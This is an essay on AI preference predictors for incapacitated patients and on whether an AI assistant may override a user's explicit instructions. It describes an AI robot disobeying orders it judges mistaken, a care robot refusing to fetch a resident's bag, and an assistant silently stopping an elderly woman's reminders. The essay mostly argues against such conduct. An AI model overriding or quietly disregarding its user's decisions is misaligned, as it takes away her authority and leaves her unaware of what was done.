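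In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), researchers gave language models 20 examples of how a person would allocate a donated kidney, but this barely improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network trained on the same examples was 82 per cent accurate when people had to choose one patient. The examples evidently contained enough information, but the language models didn't use it well.

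The highest figure, 86.7 per cent agreement between participants and a language model, comes from Singapore. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people aged 41 to 68 to train the model to decide about CPR for them in five imagined stages of illness. The figure covers at most 75 decisions, and participants stated their preferences in each round before the model decided, which made its task much easier than inferring them from old emails. Still, six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them, and a model that is right 70 per cent of the time might help such people a lot.

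The National University of Singapore is developing P4 along these lines. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the software learns from a person's responses to scenarios, shows which values lie behind each suggestion and points out inconsistencies. The person can use it while she is still able to dispute its suggestions.

### An answer that nobody can check

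If a model predicts that Ruth would refuse a ventilator, no one can find out whether the prediction is right. She may never have considered the question, and she can't answer it now. Even if she recovers enough to talk, the illness may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that it applies equally to predictions made by relatives. They propose testing every method on people who can answer, including some who are about to lose capacity and some who have regained it.

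This would show which method best predicts what healthy people say about imagined illnesses, but people may be poor judges of what they would want when ill. Wilkinson and colleagues warn of circularity, since a model trained and tested on these forecasts could score well by making the same errors. People also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in ways nobody could have predicted. A perfect copy of Ruth at 82 could therefore be wrong about what she would choose at 87, and so could Helen, who is relying on her memory of Ruth at 82.

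### Whose reasons?

Some critics would object even to a predictor that was always right. They say that respecting Ruth means deciding for reasons she would recognise as her own, and that the choices of other women her age aren't such reasons. P4 was supposed to answer this objection.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that it doesn't. If Ruth's papers contain her views on ventilators, Helen can read them herself. If they don't, the model will rely on patterns it learned from other people's writing but present the result in Ruth's style. Helen might then mistake a prediction based on other people's views for her mother's own.

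Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether Grandpa wants treatment even if nobody knows why. They also say that a model can give reasons for people to check. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as his friend's father did after a stroke. The family can check this reason by looking up the email, but they can't do the same when the model gives a plausible general reason without evidence.

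But Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a middle case. Ruth may have written nothing about ventilators but given twenty small hints over the years, in remarks about a neighbour's last months or her own dread of hospitals. No single hint would be enough to decide, and a statistical model might combine them better than Helen could. Helen would still need to see the hints, because the model would report the same confidence even if it had misread half of them.

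### Old emails and anxious relatives

People often write for an audience, so their posts may not reflect what they value. Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor can use other sources, and that some people express themselves more honestly online than in person. They add that people also speak for an audience when they plan their care. If Helen is in the room, for example, Ruth might tell a doctor that she doesn't want to be a burden. They are right that people do this, but it is a reason to distrust what Ruth tells the doctor as well as what she posts.

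Ruth also wrote her emails for Joan to read, not for a hospital to use. Earp and colleagues would ideally get Ruth's permission for each kind of data before she lost capacity. If she had already lost it, they would ask her surrogate or use only what she had made public. They also suggest running the model on a local computer, which would keep Ruth's emails from a technology company. But Helen might still learn from the model what her mother used to tell Joan about her. Joan's replies would be in the data too, and nobody has suggested asking her permission to use them.

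Relatives may also feel overruled. If the screen shows 80 per cent and Helen disagrees, she may think she has to prove the prediction wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that families should be free to ignore the prediction unless the patient wanted them to use it, and that doctors already expect relatives to explain their views. Disagreement might even help, by leading Helen to ask whether she is thinking of her mother's wishes or her own grief.

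Patients seem less worried than ethicists. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9 per cent of whom would want a predictor to be involved if an accident left them unable to decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had decided for someone else also liked the idea, but thought surrogates should control how a predictor is used. The other five would not use one, because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using predictions in best-interests decisions too, which is where English law would place them.

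### Something she could sign

Marchegiani instead proposes a tool that would search a patient's writing for passages that bear on the decision. It would show them word for word, with the date and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. Helen could see that her mother's remark about "pulling the plug" came from a Christmas card and was probably a joke. The tool would need the same access to Ruth's emails as P4, and it might miss the passage that mattered, but Helen could check everything it found.

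Funer and Hempeler would put more effort into advance directives, in which people set out instructions for their future care. They rank a patient's explicit wishes above any prediction, however accurate, partly because a directive is better evidence. They also quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A will works the same way. If Ruth leaves her piano to Joan, the lawyer gives it to Joan because Ruth decided so, even if someone else would enjoy it more.

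Earp and colleagues agree that directives come first, but note that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes people more likely to get the care they wanted.

The two approaches can be combined. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that a predictor could draft a directive while the person still has capacity, so that she could correct and approve it. This seems the best use of the technology. Ruth could have done this at 82, on a good morning. If the draft said that she would refuse a ventilator once she no longer recognised Helen, she could have crossed that out and written what she meant. The signed directive would then record her own decision rather than a prediction of it.

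People tend to accept whatever is already filled in on a draft, so the software could ask Ruth what she wanted before it showed her its prediction, then point out any differences between the two. It could also ask what her carers should do if she later seemed to want something else.

### Margo and her sandwiches

Philosophers have disagreed about that last question since Ronald Dworkin discussed it in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He took the case of Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease, from an article by Andrew Firlik, a medical student who had visited her regularly. She read mysteries, although her place in the book seemed to jump from day to day, and she enjoyed painting and peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known.

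Dworkin then imagined that years earlier, when fully competent, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now gets pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

He distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are in things we value for how they feel, such as a good sandwich. Critical interests are in what makes a life go well as a whole, such as being a good parent or doing honest work. His argument for following the document runs roughly as follows:

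1. People have critical interests as well as experiential ones, and care more about them.
2. Someone with severe dementia can no longer form critical interests, because she can't think about her life as a whole.
3. The critical interests she formed earlier are still hers, and how she is treated now can still serve or damage them.
4. Autonomy is the right to shape one's life by one's own values, so the decision she made when she could do that still has authority.

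Dworkin concluded that treating Margo would violate her autonomy, however happy she was. He allowed that doctors might still have good reasons to treat her.

Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life a day at a time and have no theory of how theirs should end, which counts against the first premise. Dworkin could answer that Margo did have one, since she wrote it down. Dresser also questioned whether Margo is still the same person as the woman who signed the document. On some theories of identity, which Derek Parfit did most to develop, being the same person depends on continuity of memory, intention and character. If very little of these remains, the document was a decision about somebody else. This would threaten the third premise, but it would also imply that Helen is no longer visiting her mother and that Ruth's savings now belong to a stranger,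 and few people would accept either.

Dresser's best argument is against the fourth premise. A patient who refuses antibiotics today has usually heard from a doctor what will happen without them, and can change her mind tomorrow. People can sign an advance directive without learning anything about dementia, and by the time they find out what dementia is like, they can't revise the directive. Dresser therefore thought the law should protect the patient's present interests, which in Margo's case include enjoying her days.

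In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska rejected the second premise, arguing that people can value things without being able to survey their whole lives. Valuing something is more than wanting it. Someone who values helping others thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, whereas someone who wants a sandwich doesn't mind if the craving passes. One of her examples is Dr B, a retired scientist with Alzheimer's who still judged what was worth doing despite his poor memory. He was proud to assist with a psychologist's research and dismissed the games at his day centre as "filler".

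On this view, people can remain partly autonomous long after they have lost the ability to carry out their plans, and carers should help them do so. When Ruth insisted at 82 on cooking her own supper but lost her place in the recipe, she needed someone to read out the next step. Jaworska's argument doesn't apply to a patient who no longer values anything and simply enjoys her sandwiches. For that patient, we still have to choose between Dworkin's view and Dresser's.

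The answer may depend on the decision. Suppose Ruth had been a vegetarian all her life but would now eat a sausage if offered one. She would lose almost nothing if staff respected her old conviction and served her something else she likes. If they withheld antibiotics, she would lose every afternoon in the garden she has left. The more a patient would lose if staff followed a past decision, the better informed and more specific that decision ought to be.

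English law partly reflects this. An adult with capacity can make a binding advance refusal of treatment, but a refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be written, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if life is at risk. Any advance refusal is invalid if the person has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with it. The Mental Capacity Act doesn't specify whether the person must still have capacity at that point, so a lawyer could argue that Ruth's evident pleasure in the garden counts.

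### The sedative in the coffee

The Netherlands has had to decide a real and harder case. Since 2002, Dutch law has let doctors end the life of a patient who has made a voluntary and well-considered request and is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. An earlier written request can replace a spoken one when the patient can no longer express her will.

A woman with Alzheimer's, who had seen her mother live with dementia in a nursing home for years, signed such a request in 2012. Her 2015 revision asked for euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. By the time she entered a nursing home in 2016, aged 74, she no longer understood what euthanasia was. She was often distressed and often said she wanted to die, but at other times she said it wasn't that bad yet.

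Her doctor consulted her family and independent doctors, and decided to go ahead. The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman fell asleep, but moved as if to get up while the doctor was giving her the lethal drug. Her family held her while the doctor finished.

A review committee found that the doctor had not acted with due care. It thought that the written request was unclear and that she should have stopped when the woman moved. In the first such case under the 2002 law, prosecutors charged the doctor, and a court in The Hague cleared her in 2019. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld that decision in April 2020. It ruled that doctors may act on a written request from someone with advanced dementia if the request covers this situation and they meet the law's other conditions. They needn't follow its literal wording, and may interpret it using what else they know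 about the patient's intentions. But they must also consider whether the patient's later words or behaviour show that the request was not meant for the patient's present condition.

Dworkin's argument seems to support the doctor, since the woman had reflected on her life and put her decision in writing. She was also better informed than Dresser would expect, having watched her mother. But she wrote that she would choose the moment, and she never did. This could be a poorly worded wish to avoid her mother's fate, or choosing the moment could be a condition she cared about. A theory that gives authority to her past values doesn't show which reading is right.

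Dresser's approach focuses on how the woman felt in 2016. Unlike Margo, she was suffering, so her present interests don't clearly favour keeping her alive, though they do favour first trying everything else that might relieve her distress. Nobody can now find out whether her movement during the injection was resistance or a reflex in a sedated body.

Jaworska would want to know what the woman meant by saying it wasn't that bad yet. She could have been expressing a passing mood, or she could have been making the judgement she had reserved for herself in 2015. In the second case, she was still exercising some autonomy and her doctor should have listened.

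The Dutch law doesn't fully adopt any of these views. It requires unbearable suffering as well as a request, so a doctor could not lawfully kill a contented Margo, whatever she had signed. Requiring both seems right for euthanasia, and it avoids the most disturbing consequence of Dworkin's argument.

The sedative is harder to defend. The Supreme Court accepted that a doctor may give one beforehand if there are signs that the patient could become restless or aggressive, and sparing a confused woman a struggle was a kind motive. But the sedative also removed most of her chance to object. If doctors are going to sedate someone secretly, an independent person should first spend several days with her, looking for signs that she wants to live, so that the doctors don't have to interpret what she does once the needle is in.

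Ruth can't ask for euthanasia in England, but she could learn from that request when she writes her own instructions at 82. She could say who should judge when they apply if she can't judge that herself. She could also say what would cancel them. For example, she might write that she wants the antibiotics if she still likes going into the garden.

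## Should an inferred preference ever override what a person says?

Suppose Ruth, who is 82 and can still decide what to have for supper, discovers that the reminders have stopped and tells the assistant to start them again. Its user model still records that she prefers a late snack, and three months of her eating toast now support that entry. When a person lacks the capacity to decide, someone else has to choose for her, using evidence of what she wants. But Ruth has just chosen for herself, so anyone who would follow the entry instead has to explain why her instruction isn't enough.

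### A robot that improves on its orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves mathematically that a robot can often serve a person better by working out what she wants than by doing what she says.

In their model, a person supervises a robot over many rounds. In each round she orders an action, and the robot then takes either that action or a different one. The two are on the same side, because the robot's only aim is to maximise her reward. The reward for an action a is a weighted sum of its features:

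R(a) = θ · φ(a)

Here φ(a) lists the action's features, such as its cost or the effort it takes, and θ lists how much she cares about each. She knows θ but the robot doesn't, and θ never changes. She is noisily rational, so some of her orders are mistakes.

The robot treats every order as evidence about θ, the person's preferences. The optimal robot takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the possible values of θ and weighted by how likely each one is.

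Suppose the assistant buys Ruth one soup a week, either tomato or leek. It knows that one is worth 1 unit more to her than the other, but starts with no idea which. With the noise parameter b set to 1, she asks for the soup she likes better 73 per cent of the time. She asks for tomato six weeks running, and then for leek. Each request multiplies the odds that she prefers the soup she names by about 2.7, so the odds are now 148 to 1 for tomato. The optimal assistant concludes that leek was a mistake and buys tomato.

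An assistant that always obeyed would buy the wrong soup in about 27 of every 100 weeks. The optimal assistant makes fewer mistakes as it learns, and its advantage over the obedient one approaches 0.27 units a week.

In general, the optimal robot can expect to do at least as well as an obedient one in every round, because obeying is always one of its options. It picks the option with the highest expected reward, given everything it has observed, so it can't expect less than it would get by obeying. Unless the person is perfectly rational, it can expect to do better in at least one round.

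For the second part, suppose the person never errs. The robot can then rule out every θ under which one of her orders would be a mistake. Today's order is the best action under every remaining θ, so the robot obeys. Now suppose she does err. If the robot didn't rule out the true θ at the start, its estimate approaches the true value. Eventually it recognises some of her mistakes and avoids them, which gives it an advantage. So if the robot never gains an advantage, the person makes no mistakes.

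In the long run, this robot follows an order only when the order is the best one available. It gains most by disobeying the people who err most, although it learns about them more slowly. A care robot that worked this way would obey people like Ruth least, and they may already have trouble getting others to take their instructions seriously.

### The medium loaf

The proof assumes the robot has a complete list of what the person cares about. Suppose the assistant scores bread only by loaf size. If Ruth likes more bread, the large loaf scores highest, and if she likes less, the small one does. The medium loaf can't score highest however the assistant weights size, so the assistant will treat every request for one as a mistake. Ruth wants the medium loaf because she can finish it before it goes stale, but the assistant's list doesn't include staleness.

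Milli and colleagues studied this problem by simulating a simpler robot, which uses the θ that makes the person's past orders most likely. The simulated person chose among ten actions and cared about ten features.

| Robot's list of features | How obedient it was | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Less and less as it learned | Better than always obeying |
| Some missing | Less than with a complete list | Sometimes worse than always obeying |
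| Irrelevant ones added | More than with a complete list | Better than always obeying |

These results come from simulations with random numbers, so they carry less weight than the theorem, but they make sense. A robot with a short list of features has fewer ways to explain an order as sensible than one with a long list, so it has to treat more orders as mistakes. Since nobody can list everything Ruth cares about, her assistant is more likely to be in the middle row than the top one.

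A wrong estimate of how often the person errs does less damage. It doesn't affect the simpler robot's choices, because changing the estimate rescales all the weights together and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. But it can mislead the optimal robot, which also uses the estimate to decide how far the person's orders should outweigh its initial beliefs.

The researchers also propose a way for a robot to detect that its list of features is too short. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received. A robot with an adequate list should nearly always find that it would have. If the robot often finds that it would not have, it keeps obeying after the tenth order. In the simulations, this helped robots whose lists were missing features and did the others no harm after the first ten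 orders.

The check would catch the problem with the loaf, but it would miss an omission that still left the assistant with some explanation for each order. For example, the assistant might explain Ruth's request for supper reminders as a wish to please Helen, and never consider that she loses her place in recipes. The check also relies on the noisily rational model. Some assumption of that kind is unavoidable, because we can't tell wishes from mistakes by behaviour alone. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

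### Evidence and authority

When Ruth says "Start the supper reminders again", she gives the assistant evidence of what she wants. Like the toast, this evidence could be misleading, since she might be saying it only because Helen is in the room. But she is also making a decision, like someone signing an advance directive, and a decision can't be inaccurate in the way that evidence can.

The same is true of a vote. Suppose a woman who has supported Labour all her life puts her cross beside the Conservative candidate. An official who knew her might be 95 per cent sure that she had made a mistake, but he would still have to count the vote for the Conservative.

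The theorem covers only the first role. In the model, the reward depends on which soup arrives, regardless of whether Ruth chose it or the assistant chose it against her instructions. The theorem therefore can't show that overruling her is acceptable, because the model can't represent overruling her as a wrong.

An engineer could try to fix this by adding a feature for "did as she asked". If Ruth valued that at 2 units, the assistant would buy the leek soup, since being overruled would be worse for her than getting the wrong soup. But the assistant would still overrule her if it expected the gain to be more than 2 units. It would also have to estimate that figure from her behaviour, so if she got tired of complaining and stopped, it might conclude that she no longer minded being overruled.

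### What OpenAI tells its models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI wants models to serve what people value, and ordinarily to treat instructions as the clearest signal of what that is. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains that this means understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

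A "signal" is evidence, so this principle alone would let a model set aside an instruction whenever it had a clearer signal from somewhere else, such as a three-month record of toast. Other parts of the document prevent this. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that preferences inferred from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. Under that rule, Ruth's request for reminders would override the entry in her user model, however confident the software was in that entry. Her instruction would have authority regardless of how well it predicted what she would enjoy.

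*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reasoning that a model replaces a person's judgement with its own, and risks paternalism, when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

The document also sets rules for memory that would have helped Ruth. A model should distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that users can ask for a particular point of view, but a model shouldn't infer that they want one from a guess about what they would like to hear.

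However, the rule that protects Ruth from the software's guesses wouldn't fully protect her from the company that built it. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the order of authority in OpenAI's Model Spec. Some rules are fixed for every conversation, and OpenAI sets others for particular products or age groups. Below these come rules that the developer of an application can change, and below those, rules that the user can change. A company that built a kitchen assistant on one of OpenAI's models would be the developer, so its instructions would outrank Ruth's within OpenAI's limits.

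OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the revision, cites human autonomy as a reason not to let models choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. This reason concerns authority, so it would apply even to a model with excellent judgement. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

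### If rights exist to protect interests

Someone who cares mainly about welfare might accept that Ruth has a right to decide and still want to override her. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person has a right when one of her interests is important enough to give other people a duty. On that view, Ruth has a right to run her kitchen because running it is good for her. If obeying her would clearly do her more harm than good, it may seem perverse to protect the right at the expense of the interests that justify it.

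John Stuart Mill's defence of freedom in *On Liberty* (1859) is open to a similar argument. He wrote that people usually know their own circumstances far better than anyone else does and care far more about their own good, so when society interferes, it tends to do so wrongly and in the wrong place. If a machine's model of Ruth were more accurate than her own understanding of herself, that reason for leaving her alone would be weaker.

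Another of Mill's reasons was that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if someone else could design a better one. If Ruth values being in charge of supper, an assistant that takes over makes her worse off in that respect, however good the meals are. The welfare theorist can accept this and count being in charge as one more interest to weigh against the others.

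This argument relies on the assistant to weigh benefit against harm accurately, which it may fail to do. Suppose Ruth gains 1 unit of benefit when the assistant overrides her correctly and loses 3 when it overrides her wrongly, because she gets the wrong thing and nobody listened to her. The assistant should then override her only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. If its estimated confidence is 99 per cent but it is right in only 70 per cent of such cases, she loses 0.2 units on average each time it overrides her. An assistant with missing features is especially prone to such overconfidence, and it would be making the calculation itself. So even if only Ruth's welfare matters, she may be better off with an assistant that always obeys her than with one that judges each instruction.

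This reply doesn't make Ruth's right absolute. Few people would insist on following her instruction if it would cause a catastrophe she hadn't foreseen. But another person could recognise such a case without consulting a profile of her tastes.

### Forty pints of milk

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished two kinds of paternalism. A soft paternalist would stop someone from harming herself only if her choice wasn't voluntary enough to count as her own, or temporarily, to find out whether it was. A hard paternalist would also override fully voluntary choices for the person's own good. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which he thought was hardly paternalism at all, and rejected the hard kind.

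A slip of the tongue is the easiest case. Ruth, who has never bought more than four pints of milk at once, asks the assistant for forty. She probably misspoke, so following her words would respect neither her wishes nor her authority. The assistant should ask whether she meant four. If she has gone out and the order is about to close, it should buy four and tell her, since she can get more tomorrow but can't easily return thirty-six pints.

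A slip is something the speaker disowns as soon as she hears it repeated. An observer's surprise is only a reason to ask, because Ruth may have promised to make rice pudding for the church fête. In the soup example, the optimal assistant bought tomato without asking whether Ruth had really meant leek, although she might have wanted a change. The model allows the robot only to obey or disobey, so it cannot ask what she meant.

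### The unsafe bridge

An order can also express exactly what the person decided but depend on a false belief. Mill imagined a man starting to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe. He thought that if there was no time to warn the man, the onlooker could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

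Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to switch on the hob, having forgotten that there is a tea towel on it. The assistant can see the towel through a camera over the cooker, so it should leave the hob off and tell her why. It is acting on a fact she has forgotten, and the only preference it has to infer is that she doesn't want a fire, which it can do without a record of her habits.

Mill added that if the bridge is merely risky, only the man can judge whether he has a good enough reason to cross, so the onlooker should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child or too delirious or agitated to think. An observer who has corrected a false belief therefore no longer has the justification for interfering. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to cancel Friday's groceries because she thinks Helen is bringing food, but Helen has just messaged that she can't come. The assistant should tell Ruth this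 before it cancels the order. If she says she has plenty of eggs and still wants to cancel, it should cancel.

### The lava cake

Weakness of will is harder because a person may know all the facts and still do something she had wanted to be stopped from doing. In an example from the Model Spec, described by 日本時事新聞, a user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now asks it to order her a lava cake. Simply placing the order would ignore her earlier request, but flatly refusing would give it too much weight. OpenAI wants the model to ask whether she means this as a deliberate exception or would like to wait a while before deciding.

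The oldest example of such a request is in the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. When he did beg, they refused. They disobeyed his latest order, but they were following his earlier instructions rather than their own theory of what he wanted.

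Suppose Ruth tells the assistant at breakfast, "If I say I'll just have toast tonight, don't let me off." At six she says, "Just toast tonight, and stop nagging." Her two statements conflict. Under a model that divides a person into an impulsive system and a planning one, what she said at breakfast would take priority, but only on the assumption that the planning system represents what she wants. That assumption is unnecessary here because Ruth herself gave the morning's decision priority.

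It is less clear how firmly the assistant should hold the user to a request she made to protect herself. Asking whether each cake is a deliberate exception is gentle, but if she says yes every evening, she will get every cake she asks for and the request will have achieved little. Mowshowitz complains that many of the document's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A user who tells the model that she has been lying about the exceptions would be a better test.

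People sometimes want a restraint they can't undo. Britain's GAMSTOP scheme lets gamblers bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't end the ban early. The ban overrides what they say later, but it seems to respect them because they chose its length and knew it would be binding. Ruth didn't specify anything like that at breakfast. The assistant could ask her, at a calm moment, what she wants it to do if she resists: remind her once more, suggest waiting twenty minutes, or read out the first step of a recipe. Until she answers, it should choose the mildest of these and then accept what she says.

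None of this applies if she never made the request. The assistant may notice that she is irritable every morning and infer that she regrets skipping supper. It can offer to help her keep to her plans, but it can't act as though she had accepted.

### Toast and dizziness

Suppose Ruth's doctor explains that she is dizzy in the mornings because she eats so little at night. She understands this and tells the assistant, "I know. I'd rather have the toast and be dizzy. Stop the reminders for good." The assistant predicts with 95 per cent confidence that after two weeks of hot suppers she would be glad it had ignored her request.

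An English court faced a much graver version of this in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002). Ms B was paralysed from the neck down and asked her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive, but they were unwilling. One argument against her was that she couldn't make an informed choice until she had tried a specialist rehabilitation unit, where she might come to value her life more. The judge rejected this, found that Ms B had the capacity to decide, and ruled that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully.

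The prediction about rehabilitation could have been correct, but Ms B knew about it and refused anyway. The doctors could therefore discuss it with her but not overrule her. If a person may refuse a ventilator despite such a prediction, Ruth may refuse a supper reminder. Forcing reminders on her would be hard paternalism, and the assistant should stop giving them.

A system based on the noisily rational model could hide this, because it would treat a choice that doesn't fit Ruth's profile as a likely mistake. An engineer could then describe overriding her as soft paternalism, since it corrects only her errors. But whether a choice is voluntary depends on how the person made it, and Ruth's user model doesn't show whether she knew the facts, whether anybody pressed her, or whether she had time to think.

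Feinberg thought we should demand stronger evidence that a choice is voluntary when the harm is more serious or harder to reverse. A doctor should therefore ask Ms B many more questions than an assistant should ask Ruth. But once Ms B has answered them, her decision stands even if the doctor would have decided otherwise.

### As judged by themselves

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein tried to avoid overriding anyone. In *Nudge* (2008), they argued that governments and companies should arrange choices to make people better off, "as judged by themselves", while leaving every option open. A cafeteria might put the fruit before the cake. Ruth's assistant could list soup at the top of her shopping page and leave bread further down, where she could still order it.

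This is much milder than disobeying her, but someone still has to work out what she would judge better. The economist Robert Sugden, who doubts that people have consistent preferences underlying their choices, has made this objection to Thaler and Sunstein. If a customer takes whichever of fruit and cake comes first, there may be no fact about which he would choose if nothing influenced him. Whoever arranges the counter then has to decide which choice was the error, and will probably rely on their own view of which food is better.

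Sugden has also objected that when people admit they eat badly, they aren't asking anyone to steer them. Ruth might agree that she should eat soup more often and still resent a shopping page designed to sell it to her.

Sunstein has replied that many nudges help people reach a goal they clearly already have, as a satnav suggests a route to a destination the driver has chosen. That is a good defence of the supper reminders, because Ruth has repeatedly said she wants to cook. The defence doesn't apply if the assistant promotes soup because the software predicts she will come to like it. If she comes to like it after months of seeing it first, her approval will be partly a result of the nudge, so it can't show that the nudge was justified from the start.

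A cafeteria manager can't interview every customer before setting out the fruit, but the assistant talks to Ruth every day, so it can ask her what she thinks would be better and whether she wants help with it.

### Mohammed's bag

Someone can also override a person's words by misreading a request. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a design for a robot that sometimes refuses commands. The idea comes from guide dogs, which trainers teach to disobey unsafe commands.

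Their example is Mohammed, a care-home resident with respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax by fetching his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him chewing gum that is nearby instead. He insists on the bag.

The robot reasons in five steps, starting from fixed objectives that include his physical and mental health. It then identifies that he wants to relax at the moment. Next it infers from his insistence on the bag that he wants to do so by smoking. It checks this plan against the fixed objectives and finds a conflict, which it finally tries to resolve. It apologises, refuses to fetch the bag, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse. To a visitor without his health problems, it might say only that the home doesn't allow smoking.

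The inference in the third step is weak. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment. In that case he would insist on the bag and refuse the gum just as firmly, so his insistence doesn't show which of the two he wants. The robot could ask him what he wants from the bag, but it is designed to treat the matter as settled once he insists.

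A guide dog that stops at the kerb prevents an accident that its handler can't see coming and certainly doesn't want, as in the case of the bridge. But Mohammed may want the cigarette, and he presumably knows what smoking does to his lungs. Paster and colleagues admit that their approach assumes he shares the robot's aim of protecting his health, although he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. If he doesn't share that aim, the robot's refusal is hard paternalism. They also leave it to designers to decide when disobedience is right, and have planned tests of the idea but not yet run them.

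The home does have a good reason to forbid smoking indoors, since smoke and fire endanger other residents. That reason doesn't depend on knowing better than Mohammed what is good for him. But it applies to lighting a cigarette, not to having his bag beside him. The robot could fetch the bag, remind him of the rule, and offer to call someone who could take him outside.

### What to do with a good guess

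An assistant that never overrides Ruth can still make plenty of use of what it infers about her.

| Use of the inference | Example | If the inference is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a silence | Ruth asks for "some soup" and the assistant buys tomato | She gets a soup she likes less and says so |
| Asking | "You usually have tomato. Leek this week?" | She answers a needless question |
| Warning | "You were dizzy the last time you skipped supper" | She hears something she already knew |
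| Delaying | It waits a week before permanently deleting her photographs | She waits for something she had made up her mind about |

Inferred preferences probably do the most good when a person hasn't said what they want. People rarely want to specify everything, and a helper who has to ask which soup, which size and which shop isn't much help. The person must really have left the matter open, though. Ruth had told only Helen that she wanted to go on cooking, so the assistant had no stated preference to follow when it stopped her supper reminders. But it withdrew help that Ruth was already getting, and it didn't tell her.

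Asking takes more of a person's attention, so it makes sense to save it for when a mistake would matter. KIberblick describes an example from the Model Spec in which a model pays a user's bills automatically but checks with her first if the bank details on a bill have changed. Paying the usual electricity company is a safe guess, but new details could send her money to a stranger. The assistant also shouldn't question only the answers it dislikes. If it accepts "soup" at once but always queries "toast", Ruth will soon learn that saying "soup" avoids further questions.

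Warnings can turn into pressure in the same way. Reminding Ruth once about dizziness gives her a fact to consider, but reminding her every evening pressures her to change her mind. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tells its models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. A reasonable rule for Ruth's assistant would be to warn her once about each decision, and again only if something changes, such as her having a fall.

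Delaying an instruction comes closest to overriding it, because for a while the assistant isn't doing what the person said. Feinberg allowed delay to find out whether a choice is voluntary, so it should last only as long as that takes. It also suits only acts that can't be undone. There is no reason to delay Ruth's order for leek soup, but if she angrily tells the assistant to delete every photograph of a family holiday, waiting a week could spare her a permanent loss. During that week, the assistant can keep a copy but remove the photographs from her screen at once, tell her when the copy will be deleted, and let her shorten the wait when she is calm. If she hasn't changed her mind by the end of the week, it should delete the copy.
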